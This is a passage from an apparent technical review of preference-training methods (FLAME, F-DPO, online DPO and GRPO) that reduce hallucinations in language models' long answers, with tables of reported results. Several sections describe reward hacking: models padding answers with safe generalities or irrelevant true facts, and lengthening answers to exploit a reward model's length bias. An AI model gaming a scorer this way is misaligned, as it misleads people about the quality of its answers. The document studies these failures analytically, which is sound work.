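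The full recipe has 18,603 helpfulness pairs and 4,211 factuality pairs. Lin and colleagues train for 500 steps of 64 pairs each, sampling "uniformly" between the two kinds. If that means equal numbers of each, training uses each factuality pair nearly four times on average and never uses some of the helpfulness pairs. Factuality pairs would then make up half of the training samples, though they are less than a fifth of the dataset.

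### What FLAME gained

Lin and colleagues measured helpfulness on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 Turbo picks the better of two answers. The win rates below are against the model trained with ordinary SFT and helpfulness DPO.

| Training | Win rate | Biographies | Errors per biography | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 27.1% | 44.7 | 26.8 | 38.6 | 54.4 |
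| + helpfulness pairs | 50.0% | 42.3 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 52.9 |
| + factuality pairs | 40.8% | 47.1 | 23.9 | 48.2 | 57.9 |
| + both | 51.7% | 44.9 | 30.3 | 45.0 | 56.4 |
| FLAME's SFT | 29.1% | 49.5 | 19.5 | 41.4 | 54.2 |
| + helpfulness pairs | 50.4% | 46.3 | 28.7 | 43.9 | 55.0 |
| + both (full recipe) | 51.2% | 47.9 | 28.5 | 48.7 | 58.9 |

The biography, Alpaca Fact and FAVA columns give FActScores. Training on factuality pairs alone raised the biography score to 47.1, but the model won only 40.8% of comparisons. The full recipe reached 47.9 and won 51.2%. With this number of instructions, that win rate is indistinguishable from a tie.

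Factuality-only training may reduce helpfulness less than the 40.8% figure suggests. On AlpacaEval, the resulting model's answers were about a fifth shorter than those of the helpfulness-trained model, and GPT-4 Turbo may be biased toward longer answers, as other judge models are. Some of the lost comparisons could reflect that bias rather than less useful answers. However, Chen and colleagues saw a similar fall in win rate even with pairs of matched length.

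The factuality pairs account for most of FLAME's improvement on the more general questions in Alpaca Fact and FAVA, but less than a third of it on biographies. On biographies, the full recipe scores 5.6 points higher than the ordinary pipeline. Changing the SFT answers alone gives 4.0 of those points, and adding the factuality pairs gives the other 1.6. On Alpaca Fact, the SFT change gives 2.3 points and the pairs add 4.8. On FAVA, the figures are 2.1 and 3.9.

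The full recipe also makes more errors per biography than ordinary SFT before any preference training (28.5 compared with 26.8). Its precision is still higher because it also makes more correct claims (25.9 compared with 21.1). On the other two tests, it makes fewer errors than ordinary SFT. None of these models matched the pretrained Llama-2-70B, which scored 53.1 on biographies, with only 13.5 errors, when given five example biographies in its prompt. Lin and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions generally makes it somewhat less accurate. FLAME itself lowered accuracy only slightly on short-answer tests, from 69.3% to 69.1% on MMLU and from 59.3% to 58.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Amatya and colleagues later rebuilt FLAME on a smaller Llama model and found no significant gain on biographies.

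### Deciding which text needs checking

Lin and colleagues tested the instruction classifier by removing it. Without it, the SFT stage mixed human-written and model-written answers for every instruction, and the DPO stage built factuality pairs from all instructions. They also tried adding a second classifier to identify which sentences of a response need checking.

| Stage | Instruction classifier | Sentence classifier | Win rate | Biographies | Correct, incorrect |
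|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | – | 47.6% | 48.4 | 20.5, 21.4 |
| SFT | Yes | – | 51.2% | 49.5 | 19.9, 19.5 |
| DPO | No | No | 46.8% | 46.8 | 21.7, 25.3 |
| DPO | Yes | No | 51.7% | 45.0 | 23.7, 30.3 |
| DPO | Yes | Yes | 51.3% | 42.9 | 25.5, 36.8 |

The SFT rows use ordinary SFT as the baseline, and the DPO rows use ordinary SFT with helpfulness DPO. In the SFT stage, the classifier improved both measures. In the DPO stage, it raised the win rate by five points but lowered the biography score by almost two, so it limited the damage factuality pairs do on other tasks without making the model more factual. This is what one would expect if fiction, such as a story about a pig on the moon, is checked against Wikipedia when there is no classifier.

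The sentence classifier was meant to exclude text with nothing to verify, such as an opening "Of course", because a verifier that marks those words as false makes the score less accurate. But with this classifier, the biography score fell to 42.9, barely above the 42.3 of a model trained without factuality pairs, and errors rose to 36.8.

Lin and colleagues blame the classifier's mistakes. In an answer about the Commodore 64 computer, for example, it classified "It was succeeded by the Commodore 128" as not needing a check. A false sentence that isn't checked doesn't lower the score, so a response full of such errors can end up as the chosen one. Wrongly checking phrases like "Of course" is a much smaller problem, because nearly every response has a few of them, so they affect the chosen and rejected responses alike.

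### Correcting pairs that favour falsehoods

FLAME adds factuality pairs to the helpfulness data without changing the helpfulness pairs. F-DPO, the method in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, changes those pairs. In the paper's example, someone asks for the capital of Australia. One response confidently names Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", and the other says only "Canberra". If a judge prefers the first, standard DPO teaches the model that the capital is Sydney.

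F-DPO gives each response a label, which is 1 if it contains a hallucination and 0 if it doesn't. Call the labels $a_w$ for the chosen response and $a_l$ for the rejected one. If $a_w = 1$ and $a_l = 0$, the two responses swap places. Every other pair keeps its order. The loss on the resulting pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \lambda\,(a_l - a_w)\big]\Big)$$

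where $h$ is the log-ratio from standard DPO. After the swaps, $a_l - a_w$ is 1 if only the rejected response contains a hallucination, and 0 if the labels are equal. The penalty $\lambda$, which the developers set to 100, therefore applies only where the two responses differ in factuality. For all other pairs, the loss is the same as in standard DPO.

This example uses the Australian pair with $\beta = 0.1$ and a model that has already moved in the right direction, with log-ratios of +2 for "Canberra" and −3 for the Sydney response. The weight in the table is the factor by which DPO scales a pair's gradient.

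| Treatment | Value inside $\sigma$ | Loss | Weight | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, original order | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 | Sydney |
| Flipped, no penalty | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | Canberra |
| Flipped, $\lambda = 100$ | −9.5 | 9.50 | 1.00 | Canberra |

The flip reverses the direction of training. The penalty is a constant, so it changes only the weight each pair gets. Without it, a pair's weight fades as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. If the gap between the two log-ratios reaches 30, an ordinary pair has a weight of about 0.05, while a pair with the penalty still has a weight of almost 1. Pairs that differ in factuality therefore keep changing the model long after pairs that differ only in style have stopped having much effect. The weight can't exceed 1, which may be why the developers saw diminishing returns from penalties above 100. The large penalty also weakens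 the constraint that normally keeps a DPO model close to its reference model.

The data come from about 80,000 pairs in the Skywork preference collection, which people and judge models had ranked. The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were trained on a version of the same collection. GPT-4o-mini labelled every response, with strict instructions to count any unverifiable statement, vague reasoning or missing critical fact as a hallucination. The developers also had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three subtle errors while still sounding confident. The balanced set had 45,000 pairs: 20,000 in which only the rejected response contained a hallucination, 15,000 in which neither did, and 10,000 in which both did.

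GPT-4o-mini scored answers to held-out prompts from 0 to 10 for factuality, and any score below 5 counted as a hallucination. The table gives hallucination rates for three of the seven models.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.424 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Standard DPO | 0.302 | 0.080 | 0.092 |
| Flipping only | 0.280 | 0.036 | 0.064 |
| Penalty only | 0.150 | 0.032 | 0.088 |
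| F-DPO | 0.084 | 0.008 | 0.068 |

Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models and lowered it in two. The argument about helpfulness data therefore has some support from models newer than Llama-2, but it doesn't hold for every model. F-DPO had a lower rate than standard DPO in all seven, though Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more than it did before any training (0.116 compared with 0.098).

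The best-known figure, the fall from 0.424 to 0.084 for Qwen3-8B, calls for some caution. One model both labelled the training data and graded the results, without looking anything up. Its scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out shared blind spots. It also seems to have graded more than factuality. In published examples, it gave a factuality score of 1 to a playful guide to divorcing without lawyers because the response promoted "illegal and unethical behavior", and a 9 to a response that declined to explain how to break an agency's encryption. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests would therefore appear to hallucinate less.

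Results on AlpacaEval suggest that the held-out prompts were unusual. On AlpacaEval, the same judge found hallucinations in only 1.7% of the original Qwen3-8B's answers, and F-DPO raised this to 3.0%. In addition, 49% of the original model's answers to the held-out prompts were rated inadequate, compared with 4% on AlpacaEval. Much of the fivefold reduction in hallucinations may come from fixing whatever went wrong on the held-out prompts.

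### Three ways of mixing

FLAME combines factuality with helpfulness by using separate preference pairs for each, and F-DPO does so by correcting preference labels. A third way is to rank responses by a single score that blends the two. Lin and colleagues tried this in an ablation on pair selection, using a score in which a 0.2 rise in precision offset a one-point drop in quality.

The four biographies of Yo-Yo Ma from the discussion of pair selection show how the methods differ. Their precisions were 0.90, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.40, and their quality ratings were 3.0, 4.0, 4.2 and 3.8.

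| Method | Pairs from this prompt (chosen > rejected) |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 3 > 1 |
| Separate pairs, no filter | 3 > 1 and 1 > 4 |
| Separate pairs, FLAME's filter | 3 > 1 |
| One blended score | 2 > 4 |
| Corrected labels | 3 > 1 |

Ranking by helpfulness alone places a biography with seven unsupported claims above one with a single unsupported claim. Separate factuality pairs add a correction, but in this case FLAME's filter removes it. The blended score gives the best compromise of the three methods, selecting a response that is both accurate and well written.

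F-DPO leaves the original pair alone because both biographies contain at least one unsupported claim, so a strict judge labels both as hallucinated. Training then favours the less accurate one. This is a serious limitation for long answers because nearly all of them contain some error. For short questions like the one about Australia's capital, a yes-or-no label loses little information, and correcting the existing pairs takes less work than checking every claim.

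A blended score has a different weakness, because its fixed weight applies the same trade-off between accuracy and quality to every prompt. A half-accurate answer about drug doses can be preferred over a more accurate one if it reads well enough. With separate pairs for accuracy and quality, the trainer can change the balance by sampling more of one kind, without rescoring the answers. Separate pairs also keep story-writing prompts out of the factuality data, although a blended score could do this too with an instruction classifier.

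The experiments don't show which method is best. In Lin and colleagues' ablation, blending did about as well as separate pairs, but both runs also included ordinary helpfulness pairs, so neither tested a blended score on its own. F-DPO's developers compared it with standard DPO but not with either alternative. For long factual answers, separate pairs look like the better starting point, since they keep a graded measure of accuracy and make the balance between helpfulness and factuality easy to adjust. Whichever method is used, the helpfulness data should stay in the mixture, because FactAlign became less precise when Huang and Chen trained it without general preference data.

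## Pairs fixed in advance and pairs sampled during training

Most of the experiments so far used pairs that the researchers had collected and scored before the first DPO step, so the pairs stayed the same as the model changed. A trainer can instead sample new responses from the model during training, which keeps the data current but requires a scorer fast enough to rate them without delaying training.

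### Four arrangements

The words "offline" and "online" cover at least four arrangements, which differ in who writes the responses and when the scoring happens.

| Arrangement | Who writes the responses | When scoring happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs | The starting model, or another model | Once, before training | One batch of scoring |
| DPO in repeated rounds | The model from the previous round | Between rounds | One batch of scoring per round |
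| Online DPO | The current model | At every training step | A scorer that runs throughout training |
| Online reinforcement learning | The current model | At every training step | The same, plus more memory per step |

Tian and colleagues, FLAME, and Mask-DPO all used pairs fixed in advance. FactAlign trains in repeated rounds, but with KTO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes online DPO, in which each step samples several responses from the current model, scores them, and applies the usual DPO loss to the pair formed by the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

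Online reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their order. For the four biographies of Yo-Yo Ma with precisions of 0.90, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.40, GRPO's advantages (each score minus the group's average) are +0.21, +0.11, −0.04 and −0.29. Online DPO would train only on the best and worst of the four and ignore the size of the gap between them. It needs less memory per step than GRPO, which trains on all four.

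Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, order these arrangements by $s$, the number of training steps between updates to the copy of the model that generates the responses. Online training updates the copy after every step ($s = 1$), and offline training never updates it. Repeated rounds update it after each full pass over the data, and "semi-online" training updates it more often than that. With a larger $s$, many machines can generate and score responses in parallel while training continues.

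Responses are "on-policy" when the model being trained wrote them. Pairs that a model writes just before DPO are on-policy at the first step and become less so with every update. Pairs from another model are off-policy from the start.

### How fixed pairs go stale

Suppose a model calls Ma a cellist in 50% of its biographies, a flutist in 45% and a violinist in 5%. There is a 60% chance that none of ten samples mentions the violin, in which case the fixed pairs can only compare "cellist" with "flutist". DPO then makes "flutist" rare, and the probability it loses moves to "cellist", "violinist" or both. The table treats each instrument as a whole response and sets $\beta$ to 0.1.

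| | Cellist | Flutist | Violinist | Loss on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.69 |
| Probability moves to the cello | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.56 |
| Most of it moves to the violin | 60% | 5% | 35% | 0.58 |

The loss is nearly the same for the two outcomes, although the model is wrong four times as often in the last row as in the one above it. Ten new samples from that model would almost certainly include the violinist error, which an online method could then penalise.

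*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a model can end up writing text quite unlike its training pairs, especially when another model wrote the pairs or training makes many passes over them. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) similarly argues that, for models that describe images, pairs from elsewhere may not contain the model's most common errors, and those errors can stay common after DPO.

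New samples help only if some of them are good. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) analyses a version of online DPO where the chosen responses are fixed and only the rejected ones are sampled from the current model. This is close to SFT on the chosen responses with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the quality of those responses limits what the model can learn. Sampling both responses from the model has a similar limit. If the model writes ten biographies of an obscure painter and gets the painter's career wrong in all of them, the chosen response will contain errors too.

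### The case for fixed pairs

Fixed pairs give a model less opportunity to exploit the scorer. Suppose the scorer gives its highest scores to responses that use a trick, such as padding an answer with safe generalities, and 1% of the starting model's responses use it. With ten responses sampled per prompt, the trick appears at least once for about 10% of prompts, and with fixed pairs that share never changes. In online training, the high scores make the trick more common. Once 10% of responses use it, it appears for 65% of prompts, and at 30% it appears for 97%. A trainer can also inspect fixed pairs before training and remove suspicious ones.

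However, DPO can push a pattern further than any example in its data. In the pilot study by Lin and colleagues, the model trained on biographies written with retrieval made more claims than those biographies contained. Fixed pairs therefore slow this kind of exploitation but don't rule it out.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes DPO as requiring less computing, time and engineering effort than PPO, an online algorithm. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) says that online training sometimes gives better results, but that offline methods will remain useful for prototypes and projects with limited resources.

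### Evidence from mathematics and general instructions

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different values of $s$ to test how much the timing matters. A program checked the answers to math problems, and a reward model scored the answers to ordinary user requests. AlpacaEval win rates here are corrected for length, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Accuracy on Math500 | AlpacaEval win rate |
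|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Updating the sampling model every ten steps gave most of the benefit of updating it at every step. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, which suggests that new samples mattered more than the choice of loss.

In these results, the gain over offline DPO was larger on general requests than on mathematics. This doesn't fit the proposal in *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) that on-policy data helps mainly on tasks with objectively right answers. Long factual answers resemble both mathematics and general requests, since each claim is true or false but there are many good ways to answer.

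The same experiments also support the worry about exploitation. In the online and semi-online runs on general requests, answers grew longer as the model exploited the reward model's bias towards length. Lanchantin and colleagues had to adjust the scores for length when choosing which version of each model to keep. A verifier of long answers is probably easier to exploit than a program that checks a number against the correct result.

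### Offline and online training on the same prompts

Chen and colleagues' comparison, first released in August 2025, is the most detailed for long factual answers. They had Llama 4 write about 7,000 questions modelled on real user requests and on LongFact. They used 3,000 for SFT and the other 4,000 for both offline and online training.

For the SFT stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote ten responses to each question, each with a chain of thought followed by an answer. Its prompt included two handwritten examples of careful reasoning. VeriScore scored the answers, and the model then learned to imitate the most precise response to each question. Without this stage, the model trained with DPO did not reliably follow the format.

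For the offline arm, Chen and colleagues again sampled ten responses per question, and their filters on precision and length left 3,700 pairs. The responses came from the same two-example prompt as before, which suggests that the original model, not the SFT model, wrote them. If so, the pairs were slightly out of date before DPO began.

In the online arm, the SFT model generated four responses to a question, and GRPO updated the model once before sampling again. The main run scored each response by its smoothed precision, $S/(1+T)$, plus 0.1 if a judge preferred the response to the original model's, and gave no extra weight to detail.

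Each cell below gives precision (%), supported claims per response, and win rate (%) against the untrained model. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, judged the win rate. The Factory and FactBench figures cover only the hardest prompts.

| Benchmark | Untrained | SFT | SFT + offline DPO | SFT + online GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0 / 36.8 / – | 75.1 / 26.2 / 55.7 | 79.7 / 32.4 / 47.2 | 79.4 / 37.2 / 65.2 |
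| FAVA | 48.3 / 30.7 / – | 62.1 / 18.5 / 49.0 | 70.5 / 26.6 / 33.7 | 70.3 / 30.8 / 51.3 |
| Alpaca Fact | 60.2 / 30.7 / – | 70.1 / 22.9 / 43.1 | 79.2 / 33.9 / 32.5 | 79.7 / 36.9 / 50.4 |
| Biographies | 25.9 / 10.3 / – | 36.5 / 8.9 / 56.5 | 46.6 / 12.1 / 48.3 | 47.1 / 14.8 / 59.8 |
| Factory | 22.2 / 7.8 / – | 26.6 / 7.1 / 54.9 | 50.9 / 16.4 / 30.1 | 54.8 / 20.2 / 47.1 |
| FactBench | 53.3 / 28.3 / – | 65.1 / 21.3 / 47.0 | 79.7 / 33.0 / 35.0 | 77.1 / 34.3 / 52.8 |
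| Average | 45.0 / 23.5 / – | 55.9 / 17.5 / 51.0 | 67.8 / 25.7 / 37.8 | 68.1 / 29.0 / 54.4 |

Online training added almost nothing to average precision compared with offline DPO. The best-known result comes from online training, which raised average precision from 45.0% to 68.1%, a 23.1-point cut in the hallucination rate. Offline DPO cut the rate by 22.8 points and was slightly more precise than online training on three of the six benchmarks.

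Offline DPO didn't reduce detail overall. It produced more supported claims than SFT on every benchmark, and fewer than the untrained model only on LongFact and FAVA. The online model was more detailed still. Chen and colleagues report a 23% increase over the untrained model, based on an average of 23.5 claims for the untrained model. However, that model's six entries average 24.1, which makes the increase 20%.

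The two arms clearly differ in helpfulness. Offline DPO lost to the untrained model on all six benchmarks, while the online model won on five. This comparison favours the online arm, though, because its training score included a judge's comparison with the original model, while the offline pairs took no account of helpfulness. A fairer comparison is with the model Chen and colleagues trained online on precision alone, which had a precision of 69.7%, 30.0 supported claims per response and a win rate of 43.5%. It beat offline DPO on all three measures but was still less helpful than the untrained model.

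The main online run's win rate was 16.6 points higher than offline DPO's. Online training on precision alone accounts for 5.7 of those points, and the judge's bonus accounts for the other 10.9. A trainer might therefore recover some of the lost helpfulness offline by including a quality rating when choosing pairs or by mixing in helpfulness data. Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

In their example about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the model invented a founder and a number of emergency visits per year before online training. After training, it left out both and added the hospital's address.

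Liu and Wang list Chen and colleagues' model as a baseline, with much smaller gains over the untrained model than in the original study. The trained model's accuracies in their table (79.4% on LongFact, 47.1% on biographies and 77.1% on FactBench) are identical to the published ones, so Liu and Wang appear to have copied them. Their untrained model, however, scored 74.5% on LongFact, compared with 60.0% in the original study. The smaller gains are therefore probably due to a difference in measurement and are weak evidence about the method.

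### Exploiting a precision-only score

A model can raise a precision-only score by stating a few safe facts and stopping, or by adding true statements that don't answer the question. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model that could not say much about the lawyer Leon Wildes padded its answer with correct facts about immigration law. A bonus for supported claims discourages short answers but also rewards this padding. When they added a small bonus of this kind, precision and detail both rose, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. The judge's bonus is meant to prevent this by rewarding answers that compare well with the original model's. With the judge's bonus and no bonus for supported claims, the win rate rose to 54.4%, though precision was slightly lower.

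| Score used in online training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (weight 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge (weight 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, detail weight 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, detail weight 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

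The judge's bonus is only a partial defence. With the larger weight on detail, the win rate fell below 50% again.

### The same score, offline and online

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They started both offline DPO and online GRPO from the same 14-billion-parameter SFT model and used FActScore for both. They then repeated the comparison with their own score, KLC.

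Before training, KLC samples the base model eight times per question and checks the claims in its answers against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become a checklist. An answer scores higher if it covers the checklist without contradicting it. A small reward model, trained on the verified claims, estimates whether the answer's other claims are true.

| Training | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate |
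|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.7% | 53.2% | 50.3% | – |
| DPO on FActScore | 53.0% | 53.8% | 50.2% | 47.2% |
| GRPO on FActScore | 57.6% | 64.7% | 47.2% | 29.6% |
| DPO on KLC | 54.9% | 58.4% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| GRPO on KLC | 55.7% | 59.7% | 66.3% | 79.3% |

LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. With FActScore as the target, online training gained more precision than DPO but lost recall and did much worse on helpfulness. With KLC, it beat DPO on every measure in the table. Online training thus made the model follow either score more closely, which helped only when the score covered more than precision. (The online run on KLC also used a general preference score and a length penalty, which may explain part of its win rate.)

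This partly conflicts with Chen and colleagues' results, where online training on precision alone was more helpful than offline DPO. The reason is hard to identify because the two studies used different models, evidence and judges. Neither tested online DPO, so both changed the loss along with the timing. Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that the loss matters less, but they didn't study factuality. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt both offline and online methods and found that the training regime made little difference.

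Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found a larger advantage for online training. They trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on the same kind of length-matched pairs and compared the result with online training on VeriScore and on an all-or-nothing score, which is 0 if retrieved documents contradict anything in the response and 1 otherwise. On long answers, the hallucination rate was 76.2% before training, 66.9% after DPO, 51.7% after online training on VeriScore and 45.8% after online training on the all-or-nothing score. These figures should be read with caution because the paper also reports a rate of 61.9% for the untrained model.

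Adding a claim to a response can never raise its all-or-nothing score and may lower it. If each claim has a 90% chance of passing, a response with ten claims scores 1 about 35% of the time, and one with eleven about 31%. The score could therefore encourage very short answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the penalty for moving away from the reference model to prevent that, and report that the number of correct claims hardly changed. AlpacaEval scores fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for online training on VeriScore.

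### The cost of scoring during training

Online training can need fewer scored responses than offline training. Chen and colleagues scored about 16,000 responses for their online run (four for each of 4,000 questions) and 40,000 for their offline pairs. But online training has to wait for the scores. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per response, so the researchers ran its steps in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds. The online run used 32 GPUs for verification, 32 for training and 8 for sampling. The DPO training run used 16, not counting the computing needed to score the pairs beforehand.

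Another solution is to gather the evidence in advance. Li, Wang and colleagues spent 20 hours preparing checklists and reward models, which reduced the scoring time per training step from 1,056 seconds with FActScore to 127. The time saved exceeds the preparation time after about 78 steps. Chen, Asai and colleagues saved up to ten web pages for each question before training. They also checked each response in a single pass instead of claim by claim, which made scoring two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

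Saved evidence can go stale in the same way as fixed pairs. Chen, Asai and colleagues found their pages by searching for the contents of an existing answer to each question. If the model starts to invent details that those pages don't mention, the pages won't contradict them, and the response will still score 1.

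## Whether the gains carry over to new topics and tasks

Users ask a tuned model about things its training pairs never covered. If those pairs were all biographies, the smallest change is a biography of someone new. A new subject, such as a disease, is a bigger change, and a new kind of prompt, such as a request to compare two orchestras, is bigger still. Short questions differ in another way, because an answer to "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" has almost no room for adding or dropping claims.

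Most studies test only some of these. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the widest test of a narrowly trained model and proposes a remedy, APEFT (Atomic Preference Enhanced Factuality Tuning).

| Method | Training prompts | Test prompts | Kinds of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune | Biographies, medical questions | Other people, other conditions | New people and conditions |
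| Mask-DPO | Questions on 2,682 topics | Questions on other topics, biographies | New subjects, new kind of prompt |
| ACPO | LongFact | LongFact, biographies | New kind of prompt |
| FLAME | General instructions | Biographies, Alpaca Fact, FAVA, TruthfulQA | New kinds of prompt, short questions |
| F-DPO | General chat prompts | Similar prompts, TruthfulQA | Short questions |
| APEFT | Biographies | Other people, FAVA, false premises, short questions | All four |

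No study in the table tests a change of subject alone. FAVA's prompts, for example, differ from biographies in both subject and form. Tian and colleagues had the data for such a test, but they don't report how a model tuned on biographies does on medical questions.

### Trained on biographies, tested elsewhere

Yuan and colleagues sampled biographies of popular people from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with FActScore, and built about 2,700 preference pairs for each model. They trained each model separately with DPO, a simplified KTO, and three methods related to DPO. IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the two log-ratios instead of an ever wider one. CPO drops the reference model and adds an imitation term for the chosen response. RSO, also simplified, uses a loss that reaches zero once the margin is large enough.

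The tests were 44 biographies of other people, 100 FAVA prompts, 986 questions with a false premise, and 946 short questions, such as which languages Mila Kunis spoke as a child. The table shows the published results averaged over the five algorithms, with FActScores in the first two rows and accuracy in the last two. The columns headed "+ facts" show results with the remedy described below.

| | Llama-2: untuned | Tuned | + facts | Llama-3: untuned | Tuned | + facts |
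|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.1 | 86.5 | 87.9 | 86.4 | 88.4 | 87.7 |
| FAVA | 60.4 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 69.1 | 70.4 | 67.7 |
| False premises | 23.0 | 37.5 | 35.9 | 82.9 | 63.0 | 84.7 |
| Short questions | 68.1 | 64.6 | 68.2 | 74.3 | 67.7 | 76.6 |

Tuning on biographies helped a little on FAVA, but the scores overstate the gain. With DPO, errors per biography fell by 29% for Llama-2 and 41% for Llama-3, while errors per FAVA answer fell by only 4% and 10%. Tuning made all ten models less accurate on short questions. On prompts with false premises, Llama-2 improved with every algorithm, but Llama-3 got worse with every algorithm except IPO.

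Yuan and colleagues report 8.47% as the largest drop in performance. That figure matches the drop in Llama-3's average score across all four tests, including biographies, after training with RSO. On the false-premise test alone, the same model's score fell by almost 36 points, from 82.9% to 47.3%.

As the number of biography pairs grew, Llama-2's scores on biographies and FAVA soon levelled off, and its accuracy on short questions dropped sharply. In DPO runs with equal numbers of pairs, pairs with a factuality gap of 0.1 to 0.2 gave better results outside biographies than pairs with smaller or larger gaps.

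Poor transfer also occurs outside factuality. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared five preference objectives on summarisation, helpful question answering and safety, and found that they differed systematically in how well they generalised. Pseudo-labelling, which adapts a model using automatically generated labels for the new domain, greatly reduced the drop in performance but made outputs less varied.

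### Too little change, or the wrong change?

Yuan and colleagues consider two explanations for the weak transfer. One is under-alignment, where training is so superficial that the model behaves much as before on unfamiliar prompts. The other is over-alignment, where the model learns an accidental feature of the training pairs, such as vagueness, and applies it where doing so is harmful.

To tell the possible causes apart, Yuan and colleagues had the tuned model write a response, then gave the untuned model the same text up to each token. If the tuned model ranks "cellist" first as the next word and the untuned model ranks it third, the token has shifted by two places. For Llama-2, shifted tokens were about a third as common on FAVA as on biographies. They conclude that under-alignment is the main cause.

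That explains the small gains on FAVA but not the losses, since a model whose behaviour has barely changed can't lose 36 points on false premises. The published token analysis covers only Llama-2 on biographies and FAVA, whereas the largest losses were Llama-3's on false premises. Those losses look more like over-alignment, because the biography pairs all reward answering the prompt directly and never reward pointing out that it is mistaken. The count of shifted tokens is also only a rough guide to factuality, since changing one token can correct a birth year, while changing twenty may only alter the phrasing.

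### Preferences over single facts

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose adds pairs about one fact at a time:

1. ChatGPT splits the chosen and rejected biographies into single claims.
2. The model judges each claim true or false several times, with random sampling. Let $r$ be the share of correct verdicts.
3. Claims with $r = 0$ count as unknown and those with $r = 1$ as known. Only claims in between, which the model "potentially" knows, go forward.
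4. The true-or-false prompt becomes the prompt of a new pair, with a correct verdict as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected.

If the model judges "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris" true seven times out of ten, $r$ is 0.7, and the pair trains the model to prefer "true" to "false". This approach selects the kind of fact that worked best for Gekhman and colleagues.

Mixing 2,063 single-fact pairs with the biography pairs raised the four-test average in all ten runs, by a mean of 4.1 points. The published gain of 3.45% is close to the average improvement over the untuned models, 3.4 points. For Llama-3, most of the improvement came from the false-premise test, where the single-fact pairs more than reversed the damage. They lowered its FAVA score with all five algorithms, so the claim that single-fact pairs also improve long responses holds for Llama-2 but not for Llama-3.

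The format of the pairs may matter as much as their detail. In an ablation, Yuan and colleagues replaced the single-fact pairs with questions about the same people from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. Llama-3's accuracy on short questions rose further, to 80.2% on average, but its accuracy on false premises fell to 54.8%. Practice with short answers probably helps a model answer short questions, but rejecting a false premise probably benefits more from practice at judging statements. Neither result shows that the model has become more accurate in general.

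### More topics or more questions

Gu and colleagues trained Mask-DPO on a much wider range of subjects, and its gains carried over better. On 183 biography prompts, a type absent from the training data, Mask-DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's FActScore from 30.3 to 39.4. A reimplementation of FactTune on the same model reached 38.0. Mask-DPO's 9.1-point gain on biographies was larger than its six-point FActScore gain on questions like those in its training data.

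Much of this gain came from the model making fewer claims. The number of claims per biography fell from 48 to 27, with incorrect claims down by 52% and correct ones by 28%. Gu and colleagues note that the tuned model came close to the 70-billion-parameter version's score of 40.5. But the larger model made almost twice as many correct claims (23.6 compared with 12.2).

Gu and colleagues also asked whether a trainer should add new topics or more questions about the same topics. The scores are the percentages of sentences that ANAH-v2 labeled correct.

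| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.0% (894 topics) | 69.0% (one question) |
| 5,364 | 71.6% (1,788 topics) | 73.0% (two questions) |
| 8,046 | 77.5% | 77.5% (three questions) |

With the same amount of data, covering more topics was better by 4.0 points for the smallest set and 1.5 for the middle one. Both ways of adding data helped, and neither had levelled off at 8,046 questions. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, saw gains level off early when they added biography pairs. The studies used different methods and scorers, but a trainer who can afford more pairs would do well to cover new topics.

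### A map of topics inside the model

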